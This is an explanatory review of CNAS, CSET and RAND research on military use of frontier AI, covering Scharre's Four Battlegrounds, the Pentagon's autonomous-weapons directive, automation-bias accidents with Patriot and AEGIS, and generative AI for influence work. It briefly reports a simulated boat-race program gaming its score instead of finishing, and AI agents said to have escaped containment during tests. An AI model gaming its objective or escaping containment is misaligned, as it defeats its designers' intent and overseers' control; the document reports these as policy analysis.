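# CNAS, CSET and RAND on frontier AI in the military, 2023 to 2026

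## The three institutes and Paul Scharre's Four Battlegrounds (2023)

Armed forces have automated parts of their work for decades, from autopilots to the planning of supply routes. The current debate over military AI is about newer, general-purpose systems that companies build mainly for civilian customers and that armed forces now want to use. In the United States, decisions about military use of these systems are made by the Department of Defense, which the executive branch has called the Department of War since 2025. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and RAND, all American research institutes, have done much to frame those decisions.

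CNAS is a Washington nonprofit with seven research programmes and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*, 45 to 50 full-time staff. CSET opened at Georgetown in 2019, funded chiefly by Open Philanthropy. RAND, the oldest and by far the largest of the three, grew out of a research project for the Army Air Forces at the end of the Second World War. It still does a large share of its defence work under contract to the Pentagon, so its studies often begin with a question from a military office. CNAS relies more on friends and former colleagues in the Pentagon, the White House and Congress. Paul Scharre, the CNAS author who matters most here, is a former Pentagon official. According to a profile by WashU, his old university, he served as an Army Ranger in Iraq and Afghanistan, worked in the Office of the Secretary of Defense, and then joined CNAS, where he was director of studies when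 his book *Four Battlegrounds* came out.

CNAS also takes money from the government and from companies that sell to it. InfluenceWatch, a conservative watchdog site, lists the weapons maker Northrop Grumman and the State Department among CNAS's largest donors for fiscal 2020, at $500,000 or more each, along with the Pentagon's policy office. Good Ventures gave the most of any private foundation between 2019 and 2024, about $3.5 million, according to tax filings collected in Grantable's *Center for a New American Security Inc*. Responsible Statecraft (2021) asked whether defence companies fund CNAS because they already agree with it, or whether the funding produces the agreement. In reply, a CNAS spokesman cited the institute's published donor list and its policy on intellectual independence. Disclosure helps readers look for conflicts of interest but doesn't remove them. CNAS takes no institutional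 positions, so the arguments below are Scharre's own.

Relations with the Pentagon have since cooled. InfluenceWatch's *Center for a New American Security* reports that in 2026 the Pentagon barred service members from certain graduate programmes and fellowships at several institutions, including CNAS.

### Terms, and the Pentagon's rule on autonomous weapons

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time, usually built by a commercial laboratory. Most frontier models are generative AI, which produces text, images, audio or code. They are typically built around a large language model, a neural network trained on large amounts of text that can answer questions, write, plan and use software tools.

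These terms describe the technology, not what a military does with it. A decision-support system gathers and analyses information and suggests options, but a person decides. An autonomous weapon, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. The same model could in principle be used in either. With a human in the loop, a person must approve a system's action before it happens. People often call this the safe arrangement, but automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a machine, can lead that person to approve actions without really deciding. CSET addressed this problem in 2024.

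The main American rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09. Scharre led the working group that drafted it. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued it in 2012, as DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) recounts. Its central requirement is that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Those words appear in both the Department of Defense's original *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) and its replacement, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023).

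The directive sets up a review process for autonomous weapons. *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another Washington think tank, explained before the 2023 revision that the directive bans nothing, though many people think it is a ban. The phrase "human in the loop" does not appear in the directive. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and a slightly different group of three must approve it again before it is fielded. At the second stage, they check, among other things, that realistic tests have covered an enemy's likely countermeasures and that engineers can reprogram the system quickly if it goes wrong.

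Semi-autonomous weapons skip the senior review because an operator has already picked the individual target or a specific group, such as one particular formation of tanks. A whole class of targets, such as every tank of a given model, doesn't count as a specific group, so a drone that hunted that model on its own would need both approvals. A ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles under an operator's supervision would need neither. The directive excludes cyber capabilities and autonomous systems that are not weapon systems. Because of the second exclusion, a language model that helps a headquarters draft its target list arguably falls outside the rule, while software that ranks targets inside a weapon falls under it. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, from 2026, considers treating the whole kill chain, the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system, which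 would require a new definition.

Critics have focused on two weaknesses. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic's *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed* objects that neither version of the policy explains what an "appropriate level" of judgment is, and that officials can waive the review for urgent military need. The text supports both objections. The vague wording allows for different degrees of supervision for different weapons, such as a missile-defence gun and a drone that hunts for targets, but it also leaves outsiders unable to tell whether a given weapon complies.

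In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to rewrite the directive within 90 days and review it every year. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, objected that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved a bill that would write the 2023 review into law and define human judgment more precisely, including a means to intervene and records of how a system chose its targets. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, reports that the Pentagon's budget request cut the operational testing office by two thirds. That cut may matter more than the wording, because the office would have to enforce much of this.

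### The argument of the book

Scharre begins with the Industrial Revolution. Countries that industrialised quickly gained power over those that didn't, and the resources that mattered for power changed as well, first to coal and steel and later to oil. In a 2024 podcast for the Carnegie Council, he described *Four Battlegrounds* as a search for the equivalents in an age of AI. He settled on data, computing hardware, talent and institutions.

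Scharre doubts the usual view that China has the advantage in data because it has more people and laxer privacy law. Divya Siddarth's *Reimagining Democracy's Defense* (2023), a review for the *Journal of Democracy*, gives his reasons: data quality matters more than quantity, and China restricts data collection by companies more tightly than the United States does, however much the Chinese state collects for itself.

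Scharre thinks the American position is strongest in hardware. A single Taiwanese firm, TSMC, dominates contract chipmaking, and a single Dutch firm, ASML, supplies the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. American companies are strong in chip-design software and manufacturing equipment. A handful of friendly governments can therefore keep the most advanced chips from a rival, and he wants them to do so through export controls. He also sees control over chips as a way to govern AI. He told the Carnegie Council that only the largest models need tens of thousands of advanced chips, so chip controls can reach the riskiest systems and leave nearly all everyday uses of AI alone.

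Scharre argues that the United States attracts the world's best researchers but then makes it hard for them to stay. He recommends that Congress reform immigration for people with advanced degrees and that the government do more to counter Chinese espionage.

CNAS's own summary, *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), calls institutions perhaps the most critical of the four. The other three are only inputs, and someone has to turn them into working applications. In a military, that means buying the technology, testing it and changing how units operate. By Scharre's figures, the Defense Department's share of the world's research and development spending has fallen from 36 percent in 1960, when it could steer technology by paying for it, to about 3 percent. It now has to import AI from companies that don't need its money, through a purchasing system designed for ships and aircraft. Some of those companies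 have also been unwilling to help. Google employees, for example, refused to work on Project Maven, a Pentagon AI project. Chinese firms have access to much of the same commercial technology, so the advantage may go to whichever military absorbs it faster.

Scharre's call for faster military adoption of AI is convenient for an institute with defence companies among its donors. But much of his programme aims to make it easier for start-ups to sell to the Pentagon, which would not obviously benefit an established contractor like Northrop Grumman.

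### Speed, brittleness and testing

In *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from the book, Scharre (2023) expects a battlefield that is "faster paced, more transparent, and more lethal". Systems that can take in everything at once make it hard for forces to hide, so camouflage and decoys become more valuable. Speed is the harder problem. If one side lets machines react in fractions of a second, an opponent who keeps a person at every step will react too late, and so has a reason to remove that person. Both sides can reach that point without wanting to, and end up in a fight that moves faster than either government can follow.

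Scharre applies the same reasoning to safety. A military that fears falling behind has a motive to shorten testing and field a system before anyone understands how it fails, and a rival that sees this has the same motive. He told WashU that he saw "some degree of wishful thinking" among militaries about their ability to control AI, and thought it very possible that countries would deploy quite dangerous weapons. War increases the danger. He reminded the Carnegie Council that the United States declared unrestricted submarine warfare within hours of the attack on Pearl Harbor, although the practice had caused much handwringing after the First World War. He expects limits on AI to give way in the same way, and the waiver in Directive 3000.09 would be one lawful means of setting them aside.

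The book's best-known example of brittleness comes from a trial with US Marines. Engineers spent a week training an AI sensor to detect Marines in the field, then put it in an exposed spot and asked the Marines to reach it undetected, which they did easily. One pair somersaulted 300 yards towards it, and another approached under a cardboard box, giggling audibly. The sensor had learned to recognize walking Marines, and a moving box resembled nothing in its training data. A second case involves a different kind of fault. A program playing a simulated boat race found that it could keep scoring points by circling through one gate, and never finished the course. It perceived the course correctly but pursued the score its designers had specified, which did not quite match what they wanted.

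We can't tell from either story how often such failures happen. The Marine trial involved one sensor with a week's training, and the published account doesn't compare it with a human sentry or give its detection rate under ordinary conditions. The trial is weak evidence about later systems with far broader training. It better supports the case for testing systems against people who are trying to defeat them, since the sensor would have passed if the Marines had simply walked around. Directive 3000.09 requires such testing in its reference to "adaptive adversaries".

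Scharre argues that machines should take on tasks that call for precision or quick reactions and have a clear measure of success, such as landing an aircraft on a carrier. With good data, a machine may also come to judge better than a soldier whether a person is holding a rifle or a rake. But whether that person is a lawful target depends on context, and he would leave that decision to humans for some time. He doesn't favour a general ban on autonomous weapons. He thinks armies can use them lawfully, but questions whether particular governments will care to do so.

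### What the reviewers made of it

Siddarth accepts most of the book's practical proposals but criticises its framing of AI as a contest between democracy and autocracy. Scharre avoids the term "arms race" but writes of a race to lead in AI and "write the rules of the next century". Siddarth thinks the choice of words changes little, because such a contest still steers innovation towards the needs of competition, and governance seldom advances under that pressure. She also thinks Scharre writes too little about what democracies should build for themselves, including how to address the concentration of AI in a few companies and how citizens might have a say.

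Scharre replies in the Carnegie Council interview that an arms race would show up in budgets, and that the best independent estimates put AI at about 1 percent of US military spending. This is a fair point about definitions, but it doesn't answer Siddarth's objection, because the pressure to cut corners that Scharre himself describes can operate at 1 percent as well as at 10. The figure is also from 2024, and by December 2026 the Pentagon was setting deadlines for a new Autonomous Warfare Command (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Scharre has since offered more on governance. He wants independent testing of the most capable models, and he would share safety technology even with rivals, as the United States once did with the locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

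In *Comment on Scharre*, written for the National Bureau of Economic Research after a 2024 conference, the economist Daniel Gross asks whether controlling the four resources is enough. Business strategists learned that a firm's assets yield an advantage only when they work together, and Gross thinks the same is true of armies. The US Army's Future Combat Systems and the US Coast Guard's Deepwater programme both tried to link many platforms into one network, and both failed because they were too complex. Scharre's emphasis on institutions partly addresses this problem, since better organisations integrate better, but it doesn't cover the engineering needed to make sensors, networks and computers work as a single system in combat.

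Gross also expects the early gains to come away from the front, in maintenance, recruiting and the review of surveillance video. During the Gulf War, a decision-support tool for routing supplies and personnel reportedly saved as much money as the Pentagon's research agency DARPA had spent on AI in thirty years. The estimate is old and may be generous, but hardly anyone opposes this use. Gross still reaches a conclusion close to Scharre's. He argues that countries should build up the four resources before a war, since wars speed up innovation and draw on existing science and industry.

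Peter McCluskey's *Book review* is the least friendly of the three. He asks why Scharre calls data, computing power, talent and institutions "battlegrounds" when "resources" would do. He is half right. Governments do fight over chips and researchers, which one country can deny to another or lure away, but they can't capture a rival's institutions, such as its procurement office. McCluskey also accuses Scharre of steering readers towards war with China, pointing to the quarter of the book that describes Chinese repression. This accusation goes too far. Scharre's proposals concern export controls, visas and purchasing rules, and he wants to share safety technology with competitors, so he is not obviously preparing for war.

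McCluskey's criticism of the book's view of AI has held up much better. Scharre treats AI as a tool for waging war and seldom imagines it doing work it couldn't already do in 2022. He wrote that we needn't fear robots overthrowing their masters, "or at least not anytime soon". McCluskey thought this assumed much slower progress than was likely. By late 2026 CNAS itself was publishing on AI agents that had escaped containment during tests at four companies.

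The book came out in February 2023, before armed forces made serious use of large language models, and several of its judgments are now dated. By McCluskey's account, Scharre suggested that the military would want to rebuild such models from scratch because nobody could vet a commercial laboratory's training data for security risks. By January 2026 the Pentagon was instead telling vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. The reluctance of technology companies, which Scharre treated as a barrier to adoption, had become a dispute over contract terms. His picture of AI systems as narrow and literal is also dated, and he had begun to revise it by 2024. An officer told to seize a hill understands that the order means the hill with the enemy on it. Rule-based software can't infer this, but Scharre told the Carnegie Council that language models were starting to. In the same interview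 he said that the safety of the most capable general-purpose models now worried him more than autonomous weapons did.

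## CSET on human oversight and automation bias (2024 onward)

Scharre would have people decide who is a lawful target, but automation bias can turn that decision into a formality. In *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) studied accidents in cars, airliners and air defence in which human supervision of an automated system failed. They conclude that a human in the loop cannot prevent every accident, and that human oversight works only if that person knows when to rely on the system and when to doubt it.

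CSET describes two kinds of error that automation bias can cause. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the system gave no warning. In an error of commission, a person follows a wrong instruction from the system. The British Post Office scandal fits the definition of an error of commission, although the software involved wasn't AI. Managers trusted a faulty accounting system despite substantial contrary evidence, and the Post Office wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters.

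Kahn and colleagues look for causes of automation bias at three levels. Users may know too little about a system or trust it too much, its design may obscure what it is doing, and an organisation may train its people to defer to it. They treat time pressure, workload and stress as beyond the study's scope, which is an awkward omission because stress is a large part of their own account of the deadliest military accident they describe.

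CSET uses Tesla as its case study of automation bias at the user level. In 2016 a driver died when the company's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky. He had been watching a film and had ignored several alerts to keep his hands on the wheel. A few weeks earlier, Tesla's president had tested the system and written that he kept missing exits because he was immersed in emails and calls. American regulators later found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable misuse appeared to play a part. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars and added more alerts through a software update, but it did not train drivers. Four months later the regulators opened an investigation into whether the update worked.

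Airline pilots have far more training, so the aviation cases are better evidence about design. Airbus software stops a pilot from exceeding the aircraft's safe limits, while Boeing's warns the pilot but allows an override. Both approaches have good safety records when the manufacturer applies them consistently. Boeing departed from its principles when it added stabilising software to the 737 Max without explaining it properly to pilots, and 346 people died in the crashes that followed. On Air France Flight 447 in 2009, ice caused inconsistent speed readings and the autopilot shut off. The crew stalled the Airbus amid numerous alerts, and investigators worried that years of automated protection had weakened pilots' skills.

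### Patriot and AEGIS

The military case compares the Army's Patriot with the Navy's AEGIS. Both systems track aircraft and missiles by radar, guide interceptors towards them, and let operators choose how much of the work to automate. Kahn and colleagues match the two systems' automation settings as follows.

| Degree of automation | AEGIS (Navy) | Patriot (Army) |
|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | The operator labels each radar track as friend, unknown or hostile | The operator does the same |
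| Automatic identification | Separate settings query an aircraft's friend-or-foe transponder, label tracks and remove clutter | The system labels each track |
| Automatic warning, human firing | The system picks out threats and alerts operators, who must fire | The system also ranks threats, and operators must fire |
| Automatic firing | The system fires at anything that meets set criteria, unless an operator stops it | The system does the same |

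The two services used these similar settings very differently. Army guidance from 2002 made automatic firing the default for Patriot, because ballistic missiles leave crews very little time. Training relied on rote drills, and Patriot's reputation from the 1991 Gulf War added to the crews' confidence. According to an assessment that Kahn and colleagues quote, operators leaned towards "reacting quickly, engaging early, and trusting the system without question".

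The Navy spread the work of identifying a radar track among several qualified sailors, who could do it by hand even with AEGIS in an automatic mode. One of its training manuals warned that the friend-or-foe equipment might be malfunctioning and told crews to get as many aircraft as possible to look at a doubtful contact. But the manual dates from 1991, three years after the Navy's worst accident with AEGIS, so it is weak evidence of what the crew in that accident had learned. The same passage also told sailors to assume that a contact was an enemy if time was short and the correct reply didn't come, so a crew that doubted its equipment might still fire.

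Patriot's accidents happened in the first weeks of the 2003 invasion of Iraq. According to Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, a battery shot down a British Tornado on 22 March, killing both crew members. The system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it, without casualties. A battery then shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that the system had classified as a ballistic missile, killing the pilot.

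The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Pentagon, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Batteries engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they defended, and none did any damage.

On 3 July 1988, the USS *Vincennes*, which used the AEGIS combat system, shot down Iran Air Flight 655 and killed all 290 people aboard. The ship was fighting Iranian boats, intelligence had warned of an attack that weekend, and an Iraqi jet had struck another American ship, the USS *Stark*, a year earlier. AEGIS correctly showed the airliner climbing, but the crew reported a descending military aircraft and fired. Kahn and colleagues treat this as the reverse of automation bias, since the crew would have done better to trust the system.

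### Why human approval failed

In some of the 2003 incidents, Patriot was in semi-automatic mode and could not fire without an operator's approval, but that approval could mean little. In the F/A-18 case, the operator accepted the system's recommendation to fire "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him", according to a Center for Naval Analyses report that Brookings quotes.

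Patriot crews had little of the separate information, time or reason for doubt that makes a second opinion useful. The battery that shot down the Tornado was still waiting for its communications equipment to arrive from the United States, so its crew saw little of the airspace beyond its own radar. A British inquiry found that the crew had about one minute to decide. The friend-or-foe signal that should have identified the jet failed, and training had not taught the operators to question the display. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who helped study the accidents and later wrote about them for CNAS in *Patriot Wars* (2017), thinks people are very poor at watching an automated system and stepping in when it makes a mistake.

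The number of friendly aircraft made the problem worse. According to the Defense Science Board, coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the first 30 days, while Patriot faced nine missile attacks. Even if the system had classified 99.9 percent of friendly sorties correctly, a rate invented here for illustration, mistaking the rest for missiles would have produced about 41 false alarms. If it had also caught all nine real threats, only 18 percent of its alarms would have been correct, and an operator who approved every alarm would have been wrong more than four times out of five.

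In a war with 500 missiles and 5,000 friendly sorties, the same error rate would produce five false alarms against 500 real threats, and trusting the system would be sensible. The Army had prepared for heavy missile attacks of this kind. In the actual war, Patriot fired on two friendly aircraft, which was about one for every 20,000 sorties but nearly a fifth of the targets it fired on. The board also noted that about 60 Patriot units were watching the sky, which created millions of chances to misidentify a friendly aircraft.

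The board recommended more operator control. The Army's later rules, as Brookings describes them, let crews engage aircraft only in manual mode, but crews still typically engage ballistic missiles automatically. That division makes sense because friendly aircraft are numerous and missiles leave crews the least time to respond.

### Was it the crew or the software?

Kahn and colleagues chose a few well-known accidents, so their cases can show how supervision fails but not how often, or whether the Army's approach was more dangerous than the Navy's. Counting deaths would make the Navy's look far worse, 290 to three, but that difference reflects the size of an airliner more than doctrine. Kahn and colleagues accept that both services have used their systems successfully for decades and that neither approach is fail-safe.

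In *Machine Failing*, Jeffrey Ding (2024), a political scientist at George Washington University, traces the causes further back, to the way the Pentagon buys software. Under the "waterfall" method, officials fix the requirements first, a contractor designs and builds the system, and the people who will operate it can comment only near the end. By then, a confusing display or a known fault is too expensive to change.

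His evidence on the *Vincennes* complicates the claim that AEGIS was right and the crew wrong. The display gave the airliner's altitude but not whether it was rising or falling. To find out, operators had to compare readings from different moments, in their heads or on paper, during a battle. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on warships in Vietnam, argued in the 1970s for an indicator showing the change in altitude, but lost. He recalled that the Navy reviewed the software requirements in a single meeting of a few hours.

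Ding raises the possibility that AEGIS also gave the airliner a new track number without alerting the crew and attached its old number to a US Navy plane that was coming in to land. In that case, sailors who asked about the old number would have received data on an aircraft that was actually descending. The Pentagon's 153-page investigation doesn't mention RCA.

Patriot's friend-or-foe system had already performed badly in training exercises, and the Defense Science Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Operational tests had also shown that Patriot might mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected the fault nor included it in operator training. Earlier, in 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran caused a Patriot battery to miss a Scud missile, which killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists knew of the error and had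 written a patch, but gave it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the computer that long without restarting it.

The known faults are Ding's best evidence, because operators could not have fixed a friend-or-foe signal by being more alert. His explanation is weaker for the F/A-18, where radars working close together produced a false missile track that he concedes would have been hard to foresee. The Army's failure to warn operators about a known risk is also a training failure, as Kahn and colleagues would expect. Ding's method has limits much like theirs. He picked three accidents, all American, and one success, the flight-planning software for the 2021 Kabul airlift, which engineers patched within 12 hours of an outage. The airlift lasted only 17 days, and an error in that software was less likely to kill anyone.

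The two accounts are mostly compatible, and design is one of the three levels in the CSET study. They differ on where to spend money and effort. If Ding is right, training and certifying operators comes too late to remove the worst hazards, and the Pentagon should involve operators while engineers can still change the design. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from an advocacy group, takes a similar view of AI weapons and calls for certification before the government awards a contract.

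### Language models and decision support

Neither study of these accidents covers language models. A Patriot display gave its operator a label and a recommendation, whereas a language model can also give reasons for its answer. In *AI for Military Decision-Making*, Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) warn that those reasons may not reflect how the model reached its answer, and cite research in which such explanations made people more willing to accept wrong advice. Washington Technology's *The real danger of military AI isn't killer robots* (2026) reports two newer findings. Wharton researchers found that people who use language models spend less and less time checking the results, and sometimes follow a model even when they know it is wrong. A Princeton paper found that a popular chatbot's default answers made users more confident without bringing them closer to the truth. Trained staff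 officers may do better, although the Patriot crews were also trained.

For decision-support systems, which Directive 3000.09 doesn't cover, Probasco and colleagues say commanders should ask whether a system has a clear purpose, whether its data support its conclusions, and how well the people and the software work together.

On these tests, the authors are comfortable with predicting where a ballistic missile will land, because the physics is well understood. They are sceptical of predicting uprisings from social media, because there have been at most a few hundred to learn from and what people post is a poor guide to what they will do. Nor will more data show what an enemy will do next, just as a thousand coin tosses show the odds but not the next result.

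The CSET researchers see nothing inherently wrong with using language models for decision support, but they think a tool's suitability depends on who uses it. A tool that summarises reports may suit a trained intelligence officer, who can notice what it left out, but not a senior commander who can't. They worry most about products that companies present as an all-purpose "battle buddy", able to analyse intelligence, draft plans and send commands to a drone, because operators will tend to use these products in ways their makers haven't tested.

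The authors' conditions resemble the Navy's strict rules for when its last-ditch ship defence gun may fire by itself. A commander would authorise a system for a particular time, place and purpose, and withdraw it when circumstances change. Operators involved in lethal decisions would have to pass examinations, and their units would need regular recertification. Each unit would have an officer responsible for AI safety, who would report failures to a central archive, and some of the reports would be made public. The authors acknowledge that these measures concern people and organisations rather than technology. The measures would record accidents caused by a badly designed display but would not correct the design.

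### Ammunition and air tasking

CSET's next study, *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, July 2026), comes closer to Ding's remedy. It recommends that operators and software engineers build systems together and improve them in use. The example it follows is the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence and other data to help staff choose targets and send fire orders. With Maven, 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps did targeting work that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. *Beyond Targeting* looks for other staff work that might benefit as much.

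Ammunition resupply is one of their two cases, since artillery that fires faster also runs out of ammunition faster. Planners currently gather stock reports from each unit, then arrange deliveries by voice, email and chat. The reports have a reputation for being incomplete and inaccurate. The proposed system would combine current stocks with planned targets and keep a draft order ready for a commander to approve. It would also plan delivery routes using data on trucks, roads and threats.

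The other case is the joint air tasking cycle, the 72-hour process that turns a commander's guidance into a day of air missions. Staff rank the targets and match each to weapons, aircraft, crews, escorts and tankers. They then write an order that specifies even call signs and radio frequencies. The target list closes 36 hours before the missions begin, and moving a few dozen targets after that disrupts the whole plan. One author watched this delay repeatedly frustrate General Tommy Franks during the 2003 invasion.

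Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco would automate the scheduling with algorithms like those FedEx and UPS use for parcels. They expect this step to take a few hours, including human review, instead of 12 to 18. Software would also write the final order, but experienced officers would still choose the weapons and plan individual missions. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco reject the idea of one large AI agent that "does it all", and would use language models for narrow tasks, such as removing secrets from a document before it goes to an ally.

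Neither system exists yet. The expected savings are based on Maven's record and a comparison with delivery companies, which don't work under fire. The detailed analysis of the air cycle comes from a 2005 dissertation, although the authors checked its timelines against a current Air Force manual. A single shared target list would plausibly improve safety as well, because staff now keep separate spreadsheets and someone working from an old copy may not know that a target has since moved to the no-strike list.

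The authors' main selling point, having 20 people do the work of 2,000, is harder to reconcile with their own list of risks. They warn that leaders may cut too many people and too much time from decisions, and that officers may stop checking information because they assume the software has done so. But a smaller staff also leaves far fewer people to notice a mistake. The authors suggest that staff could use the time saved to review plans. Commanders could equally use it to strike more targets, and the software does not determine which they do. Probasco returned to AI's effect on military judgment that August in a *Foreign Affairs* essay, *How AI Could Hollow Out the U.S. Military* (2026).

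Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco say access to the military's own data is the main obstacle, ahead of writing the software. A scheduling system might find two available F-35s and two pilots for a strike, but it can't tell whether the pilots are qualified to use the missile if only their squadron holds that record. A Pentagon review found the same problem of isolated data twenty years ago. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered every part of the department to open its data to AI systems. Units that hold the data fear that outsiders will misread it or find errors in it. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco call these concerns reasonable but want the units to help design the systems rather than withhold the data. The concerns matter for the ammunition planner, which would depend on stock reports that are often wrong. A finished delivery plan wouldn't show the commander which reports were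 wrong.

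## RAND on generative AI and the future of war (2025 to early 2026)

The CSET researchers would confine language models to narrow jobs inside larger planning systems. RAND's July 2025 report on generative AI covers influence activities, which suit these models better because so much of the work is writing. These activities are deliberate attempts to affect what a person or group thinks, feels or does. Staff study an audience, which may be enemy soldiers or a whole foreign population, then draft and test messages, broadcast them and try to measure the effect.

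Marcellino, Welch and colleagues (2025), in *Acquiring Generative Artificial Intelligence to Improve U.S. Department of Defense Influence Activities*, asked how the Pentagon should buy AI for this work. The Irregular Warfare Technical Support Directorate, a Pentagon office, sponsored the study, according to The Sociable's *Pentagon looks to acquire generative AI for influence activities* (2025). The researchers reviewed current purchases, held a workshop and interviewed 18 experts. According to UNDEF's *Adquisición de IA Generativa para el DoD de EE.UU*, the experts came from the department, private companies and government research organisations.

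The authors expect generative AI to let existing influence staff do more and work faster, but not to give them wholly new abilities. To show that rivals are ahead, they cite Doppelgänger, a Russian campaign that uses generative AI and cloned news sites, and Spamouflage, a Chinese group behind nearly 5,000 fake accounts posing as American voters. Spamouflage is a poor example because, by their own description, the accounts copied messages from another social media site, which doesn't require generative AI.

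The Pentagon now has separate purchasing rules for software, but generative AI doesn't fit neatly into them. Marcellino and colleagues rate each tool by how specific it is to influence work and how much of the department would adopt it. Nearly everyone can use a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, so the department or its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office should buy and maintain it centrally. Ghost Machine, an Army tool that uses cheap technology to mimic and deceive enemy soldiers, serves one mission, so the unit or organisation that needs it should acquire it.

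Deciding how to buy a tool is easy when it is general and widely used, or specialised and used by a single unit. Software for analysing foreign audiences would be harder, because only influence staff need it but they need it in every service. A unit can buy it quickly from its operating funds, but other units may buy the same software, and the contracts often need renewing every year. Special contracts that are exempt from some federal rules attract companies new to defence work, but they reduce transparency and are hard to turn into permanent programmes. RAND recommended keeping several ways of buying and coordinating them under a common plan, which the department did not have.

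Most of the risks they list are practical. Models make things up, need expensive hardware, are hard to fit into established routines and have unfamiliar security weaknesses. The authors rule out commercial cloud storage for training data. They class ethical and legal risks as "adoption risks", together with the risk of adopting AI too late. Marcellino and colleagues complain that discussion of influence dwells on policy questions such as ethical boundaries and neglects the administrative and technical barriers.

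The report has a point about purchasing, since an ethical code won't get a tool to the unit that needs it. But the ethical questions are far from settled. A month after the report came out, The Intercept's *Pentagon Document* (2025) revealed that US Special Operations Command wanted machine learning to "influence foreign target audiences" and "suppress dissenting arguments". The RAND report had urged the same command to prioritize generative AI. It had also called for guidelines on AI-generated material, which would have to specify whether suppressing an argument is a permitted aim.

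Interviews with likely users are a good way to learn why purchases stall, because influence staff know whether they can talk to the people who buy their software, have been trained and understand their legal authority. They are less able to judge whether the tools would work. The paper concludes that generative AI can "dramatically improve" analysis, planning and assessment, but interviews and a workshop can only establish that knowledgeable people expect this. A direct test would be to show comparable groups of foreign readers messages written with and without AI, then measure any change in their views.

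### Finding and tracking targets

Four months earlier, *Improving Sense-Making with Artificial Intelligence* (Warren, Menthe et al., 2025) had examined work closer to the fighting. The Department of the Air Force wanted to know what it would need over the next decade to find a target, fix its position and track it as it moves. The hard part is combining sources, because a satellite image, an intercepted radio call and a radar return may all come from one missile launcher or from three different vehicles. Software can match such records quickly, but only if each includes details such as the time, place and type of sensor. Warren and colleagues therefore stress carefully built datasets with the right labels.

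They also want analysts to know the limits of a model's training data, so they can predict its errors. If a model has learned to recognise launchers from desert photographs, an analyst should be wary when it finds none in a forest. Knowing this is more useful than a general warning about automation bias, because the analyst can see which results to check. The authors also see a place for expert systems, an older form of AI that applies rules written by specialists.

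Warren and colleagues also advise the Air Force to adopt new tools selectively, because analysts are tired of them, and to prefer those that fit existing routines. The Air Force should also plan for the loss of skills that automation may cause, perhaps by building datasets for analysts to practise on. They would start with AI that disrupts little, to prepare the service for bigger changes later. They worked through the risks of an imaginary system, which gives the Air Force a method to follow but doesn't show how a real system performs.

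Military use has since moved quickly. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) recounts that US Central Command used Anthropic's language model Claude through the Maven Smart System in Operation Epic Fury.

### Quantity against quality

Warren and colleagues look for ways to improve an existing Air Force process. In *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, published in January 2026, seven other RAND researchers (Burdette et al., 2026) ask whether AI changes which kind of force wins. They divide war into contests between quantity and quality, hiding and finding, centralised and decentralised command, and cyber offence and defence. They call their assessment preliminary.

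They think AI will favour quantity. Their argument, as ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots* describes it, uses the square law that Frederick Lanchester worked out during the First World War. Suppose that each side loses aircraft at a rate proportional to the number of enemy aircraft shooting at it. Let A and B be the numbers on the two sides, and let a and b be the rates at which one aircraft on each side destroys its opponents. Then:

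dA/dt = −bB

dB/dt = −aA

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating shows that aA² − bB² stays constant throughout the battle. A side's strength is therefore the effectiveness of each aircraft times the square of the number of aircraft. The number is squared because a larger force does more damage and also spreads the damage it takes over more aircraft. So 200 simple aircraft match 100 that are each four times as effective, because 4 × 100² = 200².

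Burdette and colleagues apply the law to the German Me 262, the first operational jet fighter, which they credit with a nine-to-one advantage in lethality over the American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage, since three squared is nine. They suggest that nine to one is about the largest advantage any side can achieve against a sophisticated enemy, although one pair of aircraft from 1945 is weak evidence for a general limit. In their modern version, 300 superb jets with the same advantage meet 950 cheap drones. The jets' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 surviving.

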